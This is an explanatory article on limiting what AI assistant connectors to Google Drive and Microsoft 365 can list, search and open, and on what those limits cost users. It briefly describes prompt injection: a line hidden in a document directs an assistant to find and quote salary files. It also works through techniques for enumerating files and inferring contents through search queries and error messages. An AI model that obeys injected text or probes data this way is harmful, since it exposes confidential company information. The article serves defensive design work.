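# Least-privilege connectors for AI assistants: limiting how company data can be listed and searched, and what that costs users

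## How an AI assistant reaches company data

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, which produces text in response to other text. The model cannot access a company's files, messages or customer records on its own, so the assistant needs a connector. A connector is software that lets an assistant call another service, such as a file store or chat system, to read or change data there. Once a company has set one up, an employee can ask the assistant to summarize a plan or a long email thread without opening it.

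The connectors for Google Drive and Microsoft 365 let an assistant search for files as well as open them. Search makes the connectors convenient, but it also lets the assistant reach a lot of material that its user never had in mind. A company therefore has to decide how much a connector may list and search, and how much inconvenience it will accept in return for tighter limits. Its options depend on how a request gets from the user to the data and who checks it along the way.

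Each operation that a connector offers, such as "search files" or "read file", is called a tool. Assistants and connectors come from different makers, who need a common way to describe and call tools. One such standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In MCP, the connector is called a server and the assistant's own software is called a client. Google's *MCP Reference* describes the server as a proxy that translates an outside service's responses into a form the AI application can use.

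### One request, step by step

Google's guide to setting up MCP for Drive, Gmail and its other office products includes a suggested prompt for testing a new connection, "Summarize the file Marketing Plan." The assistant then makes two tool calls, one to find the file and one to read it.

Before the user types anything, the client requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument format. The client adds these descriptions to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. When the user sends a message, the client adds it to the same context.

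The model first outputs a structured call containing the name of a tool, here `search_files`, and a query such as `title contains 'Marketing Plan'`. The model cannot run this call. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the software around the model executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next step. Any rule enforced outside the model therefore holds whatever text the model produces.

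The client sends the call to the connector with an access token, a string of characters that proves what the user has allowed. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how the client gets this token. The client has no token on first contact, so the server refuses the request and points the client to an authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens. The user signs in there and approves one or more scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading all files, that an application asks for and a user or administrator grants. MCP makes authorization optional, but a connector to private files practically needs it. When a server uses authorization, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the token with every request and the server to reject any token issued for a different server.

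The user normally approves access once. Dissanayaka points out that the assistant may then make hundreds of calls under that approval, in ways the user never specifically pictured.

Some connectors need a second token. Anthropic runs one such connector between Claude and Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data. The user's token works only at the connector, which exchanges it for a second token that Graph accepts. Neither the user nor the Claude client holds the second token. Access tokens typically expire within 60 to 90 minutes, and the system renews them automatically.

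When the file service receives a valid token, it checks permissions and runs the search. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, each match can include an identifier, a title, the owner's email address, several dates and a snippet of the content. The default setting limits each snippet to about 5,000 characters, so ten matches could bring some 50,000 characters of company text into the model's context before the assistant opens any file.

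The model's second call is to `read_file_content`, with the identifier of the file it has chosen. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* instructs the model to use an exact identifier from an earlier search or listing or from the user's prompt, and to search first if it has only a title. The connector returns the document as text, the client adds that text to the context, and the model writes the summary.

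The document enters the same context as the user's request, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text placed in content the assistant reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, someone might hide a line in the marketing plan that instructs the assistant to look for salary files and quote them in its answer. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that developers cannot simply train this behaviour away, because users also want assistants to adjust their task to what they read. An assistant does this when it reads a bug report, finds that it depends on a second report and summarises both. The two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

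Surapani and colleagues describe the injected text as borrowing the user's authority. The connector receives a well-formed call with a valid token, and neither need show that text written by a stranger prompted the call. Google advises users to avoid having the assistant process documents from unverified sources. This advice is hard to follow when search is on, because users choose the topic of a search but have little control over whose files the snippets come from.

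### Delegated access and application access

When an assistant acts for a signed-in user, the application needs a scope that covers the operation, and the user needs a right to the particular item. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives a simplified example in which Alice wants to open a file through an app. OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file store, provides the file only if the app holds the scope `Files.Read` on Alice's behalf and the file is in Alice's drive. It therefore blocks the app from Alice's own documents if nobody has granted the scope, and from files in a colleague's drive even when the app has the scope.

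This arrangement is delegated access, and Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* presents it as an intersection. Write *A* for everything the application's scopes cover and *U* for everything the user may read:

delegated reach = *A* ∩ *U*

Consent to a scope changes only *A*. It gives the user no new rights, so an administrator who approves a broad scope is judging the application, not the people who run it.

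The intersection can still include far more than a task needs, as an invented example shows. A company keeps its documents on 400 sites, each a shared space for one team or project. An employee named Mara can read 120 of them. She regularly uses 12, and today's task, a summary of the marketing plan, needs 2. The company connects an assistant with a scope that covers all files, so *A* is 400 sites, *U* is 120 and the intersection is 120. The scope excludes nothing, so only Mara's own permissions limit the assistant. Delegated access therefore lets it reach sixty times as many sites as the task needs, including any that colleagues opened to her by mistake.

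An application can also have standing access of its own, with no user signed in. Backup programs and overnight automation work this way. The two kinds of access can have the same permission name, which makes them easy to confuse. In Microsoft's example, `Files.Read.All` lets an application read the files that the signed-in user can access if it is granted as a delegated permission. It lets the application read any file in the organisation if it is granted as an application permission, which in general only an administrator can approve.

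Without *U* in the formula, the reach is *A*, which for Mara's company is 400 sites. An assistant with this access could still show Mara only her 120 sites, but the connector would have to determine which ones they are, because the file service would receive the application's identity instead of hers. A mistake in the connector's filter could expose the other 280. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector supports only user-level access. Google allows an intermediate arrangement, in which a software account impersonates users under settings controlled by an administrator.

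### Live connectors and copied indexes

In the connectors described so far, the file service answers each request as it arrives. Other connectors copy files, or text taken from them, into an index that the assistant's vendor keeps, and search the copy. In a 2026 whitepaper on rival AI tools, Microsoft calls the first design federated and the second synced. The vendor's own index makes search faster, but it needs its own record of who may read what, and that record is only as current as the last synchronisation.

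Suppose the index in Mara's company updates at midnight, and an administrator removes her from a site at nine the next morning. The file service blocks her immediately, but the index still lists her as a reader for another fifteen hours, and an assistant that relies on it can still quote the site's documents to her. In a whitepaper arguing for its own competing assistant, Copilot, Microsoft calls this interval the "stale permissions window". It reports that, as of its tests on 18 May 2026, the synced connectors of ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise reflected permissions as they stood at the last sync. The delay follows from the design, whether or not Microsoft's tests are reliable, because the index updates permissions only when it syncs.

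In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone must update the remembered results whenever authority changes. A copied permission is such a result. A vendor can shorten the time the copy is out of date by synchronising more often, or avoid relying on an outdated copy by checking with the file service before showing each result, which gives up some of the speed that justified the copy.

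Live connectors also leave copies of company data behind. Anthropic's connector fetches content only during a query and does not cache files, but Claude's stored chats retain the results of tool calls. If Mara loses access to a site on Tuesday, Monday's conversation may still contain text from it. A synced index holds more than the chat does, because it may include everything the company connected rather than only what she asked about.

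### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also states the principle of least privilege, which underlies any attempt to narrow a connector. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

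"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" opens with an example that also applies well to connectors. An airline lets a reservation agent cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for the flights he handles. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both agents work with the same records, but the reservation agent can use only those of passengers he can already name.

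Developers of conventional software can decide in advance which privileges it needs, because it does a fixed set of things. The maker of a phone app, for example, declares the permissions the app requires. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an assistant's tasks are not fixed in this way. They imagine a user who asks an assistant to post a comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The assistant only needs to reach that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the assistant needs permission to read it instead of permission to write.

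Mara's request is harder still, because "summarise the marketing plan" doesn't specify a site. Only 2 of her 120 sites hold the relevant documents, and the usual way to find them is to search all 120. A rule could limit the assistant to those two sites from the start only if someone already knew which they were. Mara could point the assistant to the documents herself, but she would lose some of the convenience she uses it for.

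A company can apply least privilege at several points along the request path, starting with the set of tools shown to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification allows a server to show only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, and users of Anthropic's connector can switch off individual tools during a chat. A model is unlikely to call a tool that is not in its context, but hiding a tool is weak protection on its own because a client could still send the call. The specification also requires servers to apply proper access controls.

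When the client calls a tool, the server can check whether the token's scopes allow the operation. If a scope is missing, MCP recommends that the server refuse the call and name the required scope so that the client can request it. Google's scopes distinguish between some operations. For example, a token that covers only file metadata can be used to call `search_files` but not `read_file_content`.

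How much data a tool call can reach depends as much on its arguments as on the choice of tool. A Drive search for the word "plan" can cover everything Mara may read, but adding a clause that names a folder limits the search to that folder. MCP allows a server to require different scopes for different arguments. A connector could go further and refuse any search from Mara that does not name one of her two sites.

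Finally, a connector can limit how much data each search returns. Google's search tool can shorten snippets to about 1,000 characters or leave them out, and it can return fewer matches per page. Google offers the snippet settings mainly to save space in the model's context, and the model sets them when it calls the tool, so they become a security limit only if software outside the model fixes their values. If Mara's search for the marketing plan also turns up a salary review, the default setting may put 5,000 characters of the review into the context. With snippets off, the model would get the title and other details about the file, although Microsoft's whitepaper lists file names and paths among the things that can reveal a sensitive project.

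## Listing, searching and opening by identifier

Mara's assistant could reach the marketing plan by listing everything in her account, searching for the plan by title, or opening a link she pastes into the chat. All three put the same document into the model's context, but the assistant receives very different amounts of other material first. The operations also differ in what the caller (the person or program sending the request) has to know beforehand.

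Listing returns the items in a location, such as an account, a drive or a folder. The caller needs to know only the location, so the results can reveal items the caller had no reason to suspect were there.

A search returns the items that meet a condition, usually containing certain words. The caller has to know or guess something about the item, and then learns about every match, including those unrelated to the task. Even an empty result is informative, because it suggests that no item the caller can read meets the condition.

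Opening by identifier retrieves one item whose link, number or other identifier the caller already has. Someone must have supplied that identifier, such as a colleague who sent Mara the link. The result reveals the item's contents and nothing about other items, unless the text links to them. Some documents consist mostly of links, such as a project's index page, which might link to forty others.

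Listing returns every item in a chosen place that the caller may read, usually a page at a time. Searching returns the readable items that meet a condition. Opening takes an identifier and returns that item's contents if the caller may read it. A list is a search whose condition every item in that place meets, so the two are hard to separate in practice. Both allow enumeration, which means finding out which items exist without knowing them beforehand. Opening allows it only if the caller can guess valid identifiers.

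### The read tools of Google's Drive server

Google lists fifteen tools for its Drive MCP server. Nine of them retrieve data rather than change it, and four of those nine show how much the retrieval tools vary.

| Tool | Operation | What the caller supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_recent_files` | Listing | Nothing | The user's files, newest first, ten to a page by default |
| `list_shared_drives` | Listing | Nothing about any particular drive | The shared drives, which belong to teams instead of individuals |
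| `search_files` | Searching | A query | Files that match the query |
| `read_file_content` | Opening by identifier | An exact file identifier | The text of one file, with its comments on request |

The tools' names are only a rough guide to what they do. `list_file_revisions` sounds like a listing tool, but it deals with the versions of one file, so it belongs with opening. `get_file_metadata` sounds as if it only describes a file, but Google's tool also returns a snippet of the content unless the caller turns snippets off. An administrator who leaves this tool on, thinking it harmless, may therefore let the assistant read part of a file.

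`list_shared_drives` returns no documents, but a drive's name, such as "Acquisition of Northgate", can itself reveal confidential information. Google's *Drive.Drives.List* describes a similar method in the ordinary Drive programming interface, which lists the user's own shared drives. Domain administrators can use an option that extends the list to every shared drive in the domain. How much a list reveals can therefore depend on who connects the assistant, and an administrator who tests a connector with an administrator's account may expose more than any employee would.

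Google's metadata-only scope lets an assistant list and search files without opening them, but no scope does the reverse. Google accepts any of three scopes for `read_file_content`, and each also permits `search_files` and `list_recent_files`, so any token that can open files can also list and search the files it covers. A company that wants an assistant to open only the files people point to would have to block those two tools elsewhere, for example in software that sits between the assistant and Google.

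### How older systems separate listing from opening

File systems can easily separate permission to list files from permission to open them. Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, has done so for decades. Each Unix directory (a folder) has permission bits. According to GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits*, the read bit lets a user list the directory's contents, and the execute bit lets a user access the files in it. A user with only the execute bit can open `budget.txt` by typing its name but cannot list the directory to find it, while a user with only the read bit can see the file's name but cannot open it.

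Some programmers doubted that anyone would want the two bits to differ. In a 2001 discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, the developer Alexander Viro gave an example (quoted in Bouton, 2001): a directory holds many subdirectories with different owners, and each owner should be able to reach their own without knowing that the others exist. Another participant called this "security through obscurity", a criticism of systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. Bouton replied that the term refers to hiding the protective measures, not the sensitive data they are meant to hide.

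Bouton is right about the term, but the objection has some merit. If the file's own permissions are loose, only the secrecy of its name protects it. A participant quoted by Ford (2001) in the same thread described this situation on public file servers. Strangers upload files into a directory that nobody outside can list, and the files stay hidden until an administrator moves them, unless someone guesses a name. The participant thought a brute-force search for names might succeed but would take a long time and probably attract attention. Ford reported using the same setting on his home directory, where members of his group could reach a file they knew about but could not browse.

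Unix leaks information differently, by letting a program request details such as a file's size, owner and dates without opening it. According to the Linux manual page *stat(2)*, this request needs no permission on the file itself, only execute permission on the directories that lead to it. With that permission, a user who knows or guesses the name of a file they cannot read can still find out its size and when it last changed.

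Error messages can also reveal whether a file exists. According to *path_resolution(7)*, another page of the Linux manual, the system first checks whether the user has execute permission on the directory. If not, it returns "Permission denied" without looking up the name, so a real name and an invented one produce the same answer. If the user has permission, a name that isn't there produces "No such file or directory", and any other response confirms that the file exists.

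Amazon's storage service S3, which keeps files as "objects" in containers called buckets, makes the same division with named permissions. `s3:GetObject` lets a user fetch an object by its name, and `s3:ListBucket` lets a user list what a bucket contains. According to AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, a user who requests a missing object gets code 404, "Not Found", if they hold `s3:ListBucket`, and code 403, "Access Denied", if they don't. Amazon intends this to prevent users who may not list a bucket from telling a missing object from a forbidden one.

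This protection covers objects but not bucket names. A contributor to an AWS re:Post discussion notes that a request for a bucket that doesn't exist returns 404, while a request for a real but forbidden one returns 403, even if the user has been explicitly denied `s3:ListBucket`. Anyone can therefore test whether a bucket with a given name exists, so a company that names its buckets after confidential projects could reveal those projects to someone who guesses the names.

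Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has one permission, `get`, for fetching an object by name and another, `list`, for fetching a collection. Kubernetes' *Authorization* warns that a list includes the full content of each object, so the two permissions are equivalent for access to data. An administrator who gave a monitoring program only `list`, expecting it to see just names, would expose the contents too. This matters most for Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* gives a single command that prints the contents of all of them.

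The blog nelson.cloud demonstrates the effect with test accounts. The account with only `list` cannot fetch a Secret by name, but it can list the Secrets, and adding `-o yaml` to the command (a request for more detailed output) prints all their contents. In this test, `list` therefore gives more access than `get`, which requires the name of each Secret.

Google's Drive connector has a milder version of the same flaw. Its lists include the same content snippets as its search results, so blocking `read_file_content` does not keep file contents from the model. Under Google's `MAX_ALLOWED` snippet setting, only the overall size of the response limits the length of a snippet. A company that wants lists to show only file names has to check what they contain.

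### How search becomes listing

Microsoft Graph treats listing and searching differently for SharePoint, the part of Microsoft 365 that hosts team sites. Microsoft allows only an application with standing access of its own to list all of an organisation's sites. An assistant acting for Mara has delegated access, so it cannot request the complete list, but it can search for sites by keyword. The search looks at several properties of each site, so common words such as "team", "project" and "sales" may each return many sites. The assistant can therefore still find most of the organisation's sites, but more slowly than if it could list them.

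On Google Drive, the assistant can search without keywords. A `search_files` query can consist of a single condition, such as one on date, owner or folder. A search for files modified since 1 January 2000 matches nearly everything the user can read. Each response includes a token that the client sends back to get the next page, and an empty response marks the end. Turning off `list_recent_files` but leaving `search_files` on therefore restricts very little, because a broad search returns the same files with the same fields.

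The obvious fix is to remove page tokens, disallow search conditions that work without a keyword, and return only the best few matches for each query. How much this helps depends on how many queries the caller can make.

Suppose that Mara can read 5,000 files and that each query returns 25 of them. Suppose also that the 25 are a fresh random draw from all 5,000 every time. A given file then has a chance of 25/5,000, or 0.5%, of turning up in any one query, and a chance of 0.995 of staying out of sight. After *n* queries the expected share of files that have appeared at least once is:

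share revealed = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

This share passes one half when *n* reaches ln 0.5 / ln 0.995, about 138.3, so it takes 139 queries to reveal half the files. It takes 598 to reveal 95%. The early queries are the most productive, since later ones mostly return files that have already appeared. Lowering the cap raises the number of queries in proportion:

| Results per query | Queries to reveal half | Queries to reveal 95% |
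|---|---|---|
| 25 | 139 | 598 |
| 10 | 347 | 1,497 |
| 5 | 693 | 2,995 |

These numbers would put off a person typing queries by hand, but they are much less of an obstacle to software. At an assumed two seconds per query, 598 queries take about twenty minutes, and the assistant may be able to make them all under a single approval the user gave months earlier.

The random draw is a simplification. Search engines rank their results, so a few popular documents come up repeatedly while an old file with an odd title may never make the top 25, which slows enumeration. But a caller who chooses queries to avoid repeats can enumerate documents much faster than random draws would.

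Google's query language makes such a choice easy, because it can sort results by modification date. A connector might keep this feature but cap results at 25 and remove the page tokens. The caller could then ask for the 25 oldest files, note the date of the last one, ask for the 25 oldest files modified after that date, and so on. If no two files have exactly the same date, 200 queries return all 5,000 files. An ordinary list would also have needed 200 pages, so the cap neither prevents nor slows a full listing.

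Removing the sort order as well would still let a caller list every file by searching date ranges. Whenever a search returns the maximum of 25 files, the caller can cut the range in half and search each part. If the dates are evenly spread, eight rounds of halving produce 256 slices with about 20 files in each. Listing every file this way takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 queries, fewer than random searching needs to find 95% of them. To prevent this, the connector has to drop the date conditions too, and then Mara can no longer ask for "the plan we changed last week".

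A limit on the number of queries works better than a limit on results alone. With 30 queries a day and 25 results each, random searching reveals about 14% of the files on the first day and takes twenty days to reach 95%, which gives a security team some time to notice. But the limit has to be higher than an honest user needs on a busy day, and a patient caller can still enumerate the files eventually by staying just below it.

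They do even less against a caller who knows what to look for. Someone who wants salary data doesn't need half of Mara's files, because one search for "salary review" puts the 25 best matches at the top. The number of queries needed to see everything is a fair measure of protection against bulk copying, but it greatly overstates the protection of any one sensitive file.

### What a file's existence reveals

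A caller often doesn't need to open a file to learn sensitive information from it. Suppose the company is planning an event at its Leeds office, and Mara asks her assistant for anything about that office. One result is titled "Leeds redundancies, draft 3", belongs to the head of personnel, and was last changed at eleven the previous night. Without opening the document, Mara can infer that the company is planning to cut jobs in Leeds, that the plan has been through several versions, and that someone is in a hurry.

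Mara can open the file in this example, since the search would not have returned it otherwise. The personnel department probably shared it too widely by accident, but she would never have looked for it, and the mistake did no harm until a search brought up the title. A search can also reveal the names of files that a person cannot open. A Google Drive shortcut, for instance, points to another file, and according to Google's description of search results, the person searching may not have access to that file. The result still includes the file's identifier and type, and people often give a shortcut the same title as the file it points to. Microsoft considers this sort of metadata sensitive enough that it has tested whether assistants leak it.

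Leaving out snippets does not fully protect the contents either. In `search_files`, the condition `fullText contains 'Leeds'` checks the body of a document as well as the title, and a caller can combine it with a condition on the title. Suppose a file called "Site review" may list the offices due to close. A query for files with "Site review" in the title and "Leeds" in the text returns the file only if it mentions Leeds. A caller who repeats this for each of the company's ten offices can find out which ones the document mentions, even though each response contains at most a title. A connector can prevent this by matching on titles alone, but users then could not search for a document whose title they have forgotten.

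Refusals can disclose as much as results. If a service opens documents by readable addresses, a caller with no access to any of them might try `leeds-closure`, `hull-closure` and `york-closure`. If two requests return "not found" and one returns "forbidden", the caller learns which office is to close. A refusal hides whether an item exists when the service gives the same response for missing items and items that are off limits. Amazon uses "Access Denied" for both, and "not found" for both would work equally well.

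Returning the same error for missing and forbidden files can mislead legitimate users. S3 object names are case-sensitive, as AWS re:Post notes in its advice on errors. A developer who requests `Report.pdf` when the object is named `report.pdf` gets "Access Denied" if they lack permission to list the bucket, and may spend an hour checking permissions when the mistake is in the name. If the system returns "not found" in both cases instead, someone whose access has lapsed may conclude that a colleague deleted the file, and so not ask for access again.

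Arcade, which makes tools for AI assistants, hides whether a file exists but tries to limit this drawback. Arcade's *Google Drive* describes an error with the reason `not_accessible_or_not_found`, which covers files that the user has not yet granted to the app, files that do not exist, and files that the user's own account cannot open, all of them "indistinguishable here". Input that isn't a Drive link or identifier and temporary server faults each have their own message. These messages are safe to give because neither depends on whether a particular file exists, and the assistant can use them to decide whether to check the link or try again. A separate field shows whether there is anything the user could grant. If it is empty, the assistant should treat the file as not found instead of asking Mara for a permission that would make no difference.

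### Explicit errors and silent omissions

Google chose differently for its own connector, which has different rules for opening files and for searching them. Google's *Drive MCP file eligibility* puts some files off limits to AI applications even when the user can read them. The organisation must have Drive switched on, and the user must have at least read access to the file. The file must not be in the bin, and Google must not have marked it as spam or malware. Files with client-side encryption, which Google's servers cannot parse for an AI application, are ineligible.

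The rules also exclude any file with controls that prevent downloading, copying or printing, whether the file's owner set them or an administrator's data-loss policy applied them automatically. Google ignores weaker data-loss policies, so one that only warns people about sharing a file doesn't affect the connector. Some files are subject to context-aware access, which makes permission depend on circumstances such as the device in use. These files are ineligible if the connector lacks information about those circumstances, as can happen when a task runs in the background. A file that Mara's assistant can use while she is at her desk may therefore be unavailable to a job she schedules for the night.

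When the assistant requests a specific file that fails a test, Google returns an error stating that the item is "ineligible to be used in generative AI contexts". When the assistant lists or searches files, the server omits such files from the results without any notice.

If Mara pastes a link to a budget that its owner has protected against copying, she learns from the error that the link is fine but the assistant can't read the file. She can still read the budget in her browser. The message doesn't specify which rule the file failed, so she may have to ask the owner or an administrator if she wants the assistant to use it.

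An intruder can also learn from the error, whether they hold a stolen token or steer the assistant with injected text and can see its replies. The wording implies that the identifier belongs to a real item that some rule keeps from AI applications, which could mark the file as worth a closer look. How much this reveals depends on whether an identifier that matches nothing gets a different response. Google's eligibility rules don't specify that response, but its instructions for `read_file_content` tell the model what to do "if the file is not found", which suggests a separate one. Because the right to read is one of the eligibility tests, the rules as written would give the same error for a file that the user can't access at all, though the intruder would still need the file's identifier.

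Silently omitting a file from search results reveals far less to an intruder than returning an error. A search for "redundancy" that returns nothing looks the same whether the company has no such file or has blocked AI from accessing it. Only someone who already knows about the file can draw a conclusion from its absence. An intruder who has the identifier could also request the file directly and get the error, so omission protects a file best when its link has not spread.

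Mara can't see the omissions either. Suppose she asks the assistant which supplier contracts expire this year, and 3 of the 44 contracts have copying disabled. The assistant finds 41, and nothing in the response indicates that any are missing. It may well present the list as complete, and Mara could let a contract lapse. Google acknowledges that users may be able to see and edit a file in the Drive web interface that the assistant cannot find. Results can also vary with the address through which the assistant connects. Google's fallback for assistants that cannot show approval prompts returns only the items that need no approval.

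A warning that some results are hidden would help Mara, but it could also help the intruder. If the warning appears only when the server has dropped something, an intruder who searches for "redundancy" and gets the warning but no files learns that a matching restricted file exists. The intruder can then narrow the search word by word, as with the ten offices. A fixed notice on every search that results may leave out files restricted from AI use would reveal nothing about any one search. It would at least give Mara a reason to check the contracts folder herself, although people tend to stop reading a notice that never changes.

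## What counts as a user's remit

Mara had permission to open the draft about redundancies in Leeds, so the search that showed it to her broke no rule. But the draft had nothing to do with her work. Vendors describe their connectors as limited to what the user can access, which can mean three very different amounts of data.

Mara's account may open 120 sites, and the file service blocks it from opening any others. Microsoft's *New permissions report available in SharePoint admin center* (2025) announced a tool that lets administrators see which sites a given person can open, either directly or through a group.

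She knows of and regularly uses 12 sites, but nobody keeps a list of them. Activity logs would give an estimate, but they might miss a site she needs once a year and include one she visits out of curiosity.

Her current task, summarising the marketing plan, needs 2, and tomorrow's task will need others. Kumar points out in *Privacy programs can't see AI connectors* that users once set this boundary themselves by choosing documents and pasting them into a prompt. With connectors, a request to summarise what is happening with a customer's account can draw on several systems at once, without anyone having chosen the sources.

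A person's remit is the data their work calls for. Mara's remit is probably close to her 12 sites, but not identical. She may still look at a site from her previous job, and her current job may require a pricing policy on a site she has never visited. An assistant confined to those 12 sites could not find that policy, and search is useful largely because it finds things people didn't know about. But a search wide enough to find the policy also covers the other 107 sites she doesn't use.

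### The argument for mirroring permissions

Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector uses the largest of the three boundaries. The argument for this choice is that the organisation's permissions reflect its intent about who should see what, so an assistant that returns only what the user may open adds no exposure.

Mirroring the user's own permissions saves a company from maintaining a second set of rules for assistants. Any mismatch between the two sets would cause either a leak or a gap like the three contracts missing from Mara's list. Mirroring is also easy to explain to staff, since the assistant can find what they could find themselves.

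The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that the effort of finding a file doesn't affect who ends up seeing it.

### How closely the assistant follows the user's access

With a live connector that uses delegated access, the assistant generally returns only what the user may open. *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude*, an independent look at Anthropic's connector from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, found the list of permissions alarming at first glance but noted that they are all delegated, so the signed-in user's rights still limit Claude.

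The connector matches those rights less closely, though, when they depend on circumstances. Some companies let staff open files only from the office network. After Mara signs in, Anthropic's servers make every request, so Microsoft sees Anthropic's network address wherever she is. According to Anthropic, a rule that limits sign-ins to the company's network therefore blocks the connector for everyone. An administrator can exempt Anthropic's addresses, but Mara could then use the assistant on a train to read a file she could open directly only in the office. Device rules have a similar weakness, because in Anthropic's testing Microsoft checked the device the user last connected from, which may not be the one in use.

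The assistant's answers can also reach people who have no access to the source files. If Mara shares a chat, Anthropic hides the raw tool results from her colleagues but shows them Claude's response, which may summarise a document they cannot open. She could already have pasted a passage into an email, but she would have known which document it came from.

Connectors that copy files into an index need broad access of their own to mirror users' permissions. Glean, whose workplace search software works this way, asks customers for full control of all SharePoint sites. According to its *Permissions and security controls*, Microsoft requires that scope for reading permission changes. Each user still sees only the part of the index they have permission to see, but anyone who stole the indexing program's credentials could reach far more than someone who stole Mara's.

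### Whether permissions express intent

Permissions record decisions that people made at different times, often in a hurry. A project ends and its members keep their access. Someone shares a folder with the built-in group "Everyone except external users" because it is quicker than listing names. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* lists that group among the common causes of oversharing. Such decisions can leave data overshared, meaning that more people can open it than its owner or the organisation intends.

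Most figures on oversharing come from companies that sell a remedy for it. Between May and July 2026, the research firm Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees for Syskit, which makes software for managing Microsoft 365. Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) found that 58% said confidential content was open to departments that should not see it. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) adds from the same survey that 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff, 35% left former employees' files available to active users, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone".

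These are percentages of organisations, not of files. One badly shared folder is enough to put a company among the 58%, and a site open to all staff may contain nothing sensitive. The survey also found that 90% had a confirmed or suspected security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years, but only 39% had confirmed one.

Syskit describes a confidence gap between the 58% and another answer, in which 91% were confident that AI would show users only content they were authorised to see. Both answers can be true, because an assistant that follows permissions perfectly will still show confidential content to the wrong department if the permissions are wrong.

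Figures from two other vendors support this. In ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026), 29% of the more than 850 IT and security leaders surveyed in North America and Europe said AI tools had already surfaced sensitive data that the tools shouldn't have accessed. Petri cites an estimate by Concentric AI, a data security company, which measures the share of data affected rather than the share of companies and finds that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation is overshared.

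Public bodies, which have less to sell, report the same problem but don't quantify it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency led a government trial of Copilot in 2024. According to its *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, Copilot let some participants open documents they should not have had permission to access, largely because their agencies had not secured the data beforehand. One agency's representative called this a data management issue and "not a Copilot issue". In Norway, the data protection authority Datatilsynet studied Copilot with the university NTNU. Its *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024) reports that it is very common for personal data to be stored where unauthorised people can reach it.

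So permissions are weak evidence of what an organisation wants. The Australian official may be right about who is to blame, but the trial's participants still saw documents their agencies had not meant to show them.

### Whether effort matters

In 2024 the University of Oslo discovered that all its employees could open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committees' assessments of the applicants. In its report to Datatilsynet, the university argued that employees were less likely to have seen these documents because they would have had to look for them or come across them by chance.

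Datatilsynet accepts that such arguments usually have some validity when judging whether a breach has affected anyone. It considers them weaker for an organisation that uses Copilot, because Copilot easily retrieves information from obscure places that users may not know they can reach. On this view, a file can become more exposed even if its permissions don't change.

Suppose a company has mistakenly opened a file to all 3,000 of its employees, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it in a given year. The expected number of people who find it is 3,000 × 0.0001 = 0.3, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If an assistant raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 30, and somebody will almost certainly find the file.

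The real increase may be much smaller than a hundredfold, and neither Datatilsynet nor the DTA measured it. Long before SharePoint had an assistant, an employee could type "salary" into its search box and find badly shared files. An assistant goes further because it can run several searches for one question and read the results, so a user can come across salary data without looking for it.

Obscurity also gives files little protection against anyone determined to find them. An intruder with Mara's password will search for the valuable files whether or not the company has bought an assistant. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, writes that before Copilot, security in Microsoft 365 "happened through obscurity rather than well-planned protection". One benefit of losing that obscurity is that honest employees find mistakes and report them, as participants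 in the Australian trial did.

The effort of finding data therefore affects exposure, mainly accidental exposure, and leaving it out is a flaw in the argument for mirroring permissions. A dispute about administrators centered on how much weight this effort deserves.

### The dispute over administrators

In April 2026 a security researcher told Anthropic about a problem in the guide to its Microsoft 365 connector. The guide assures companies that users can't access other users' private files or emails. The researcher argues in *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector* that this is untrue for SharePoint Administrators and Global Administrators. These roles give users broader rights, and the connector's scopes cover all sites, so by this account an administrator who connects Claude could search colleagues' files across nearly the whole organisation.

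The researcher does not call this a bug. Administrators could already reach those files, but only through a command-line tool, an administrative portal or a formal legal search. Most never did, because it was too much trouble just to satisfy idle curiosity. "The friction was the control," the researcher writes, and typing a request into a chat removes that friction.

The researcher also argues that the connector leaves a less informative audit trail. A formal legal search records the case and the search terms, which show what the administrator was doing, while a search through Claude looks like any employee's routine query. Anthropic says Microsoft's audit log records the user, operation and resource for each connector request. An investigator could then see that an administrator had read a file, but would have little evidence of why.

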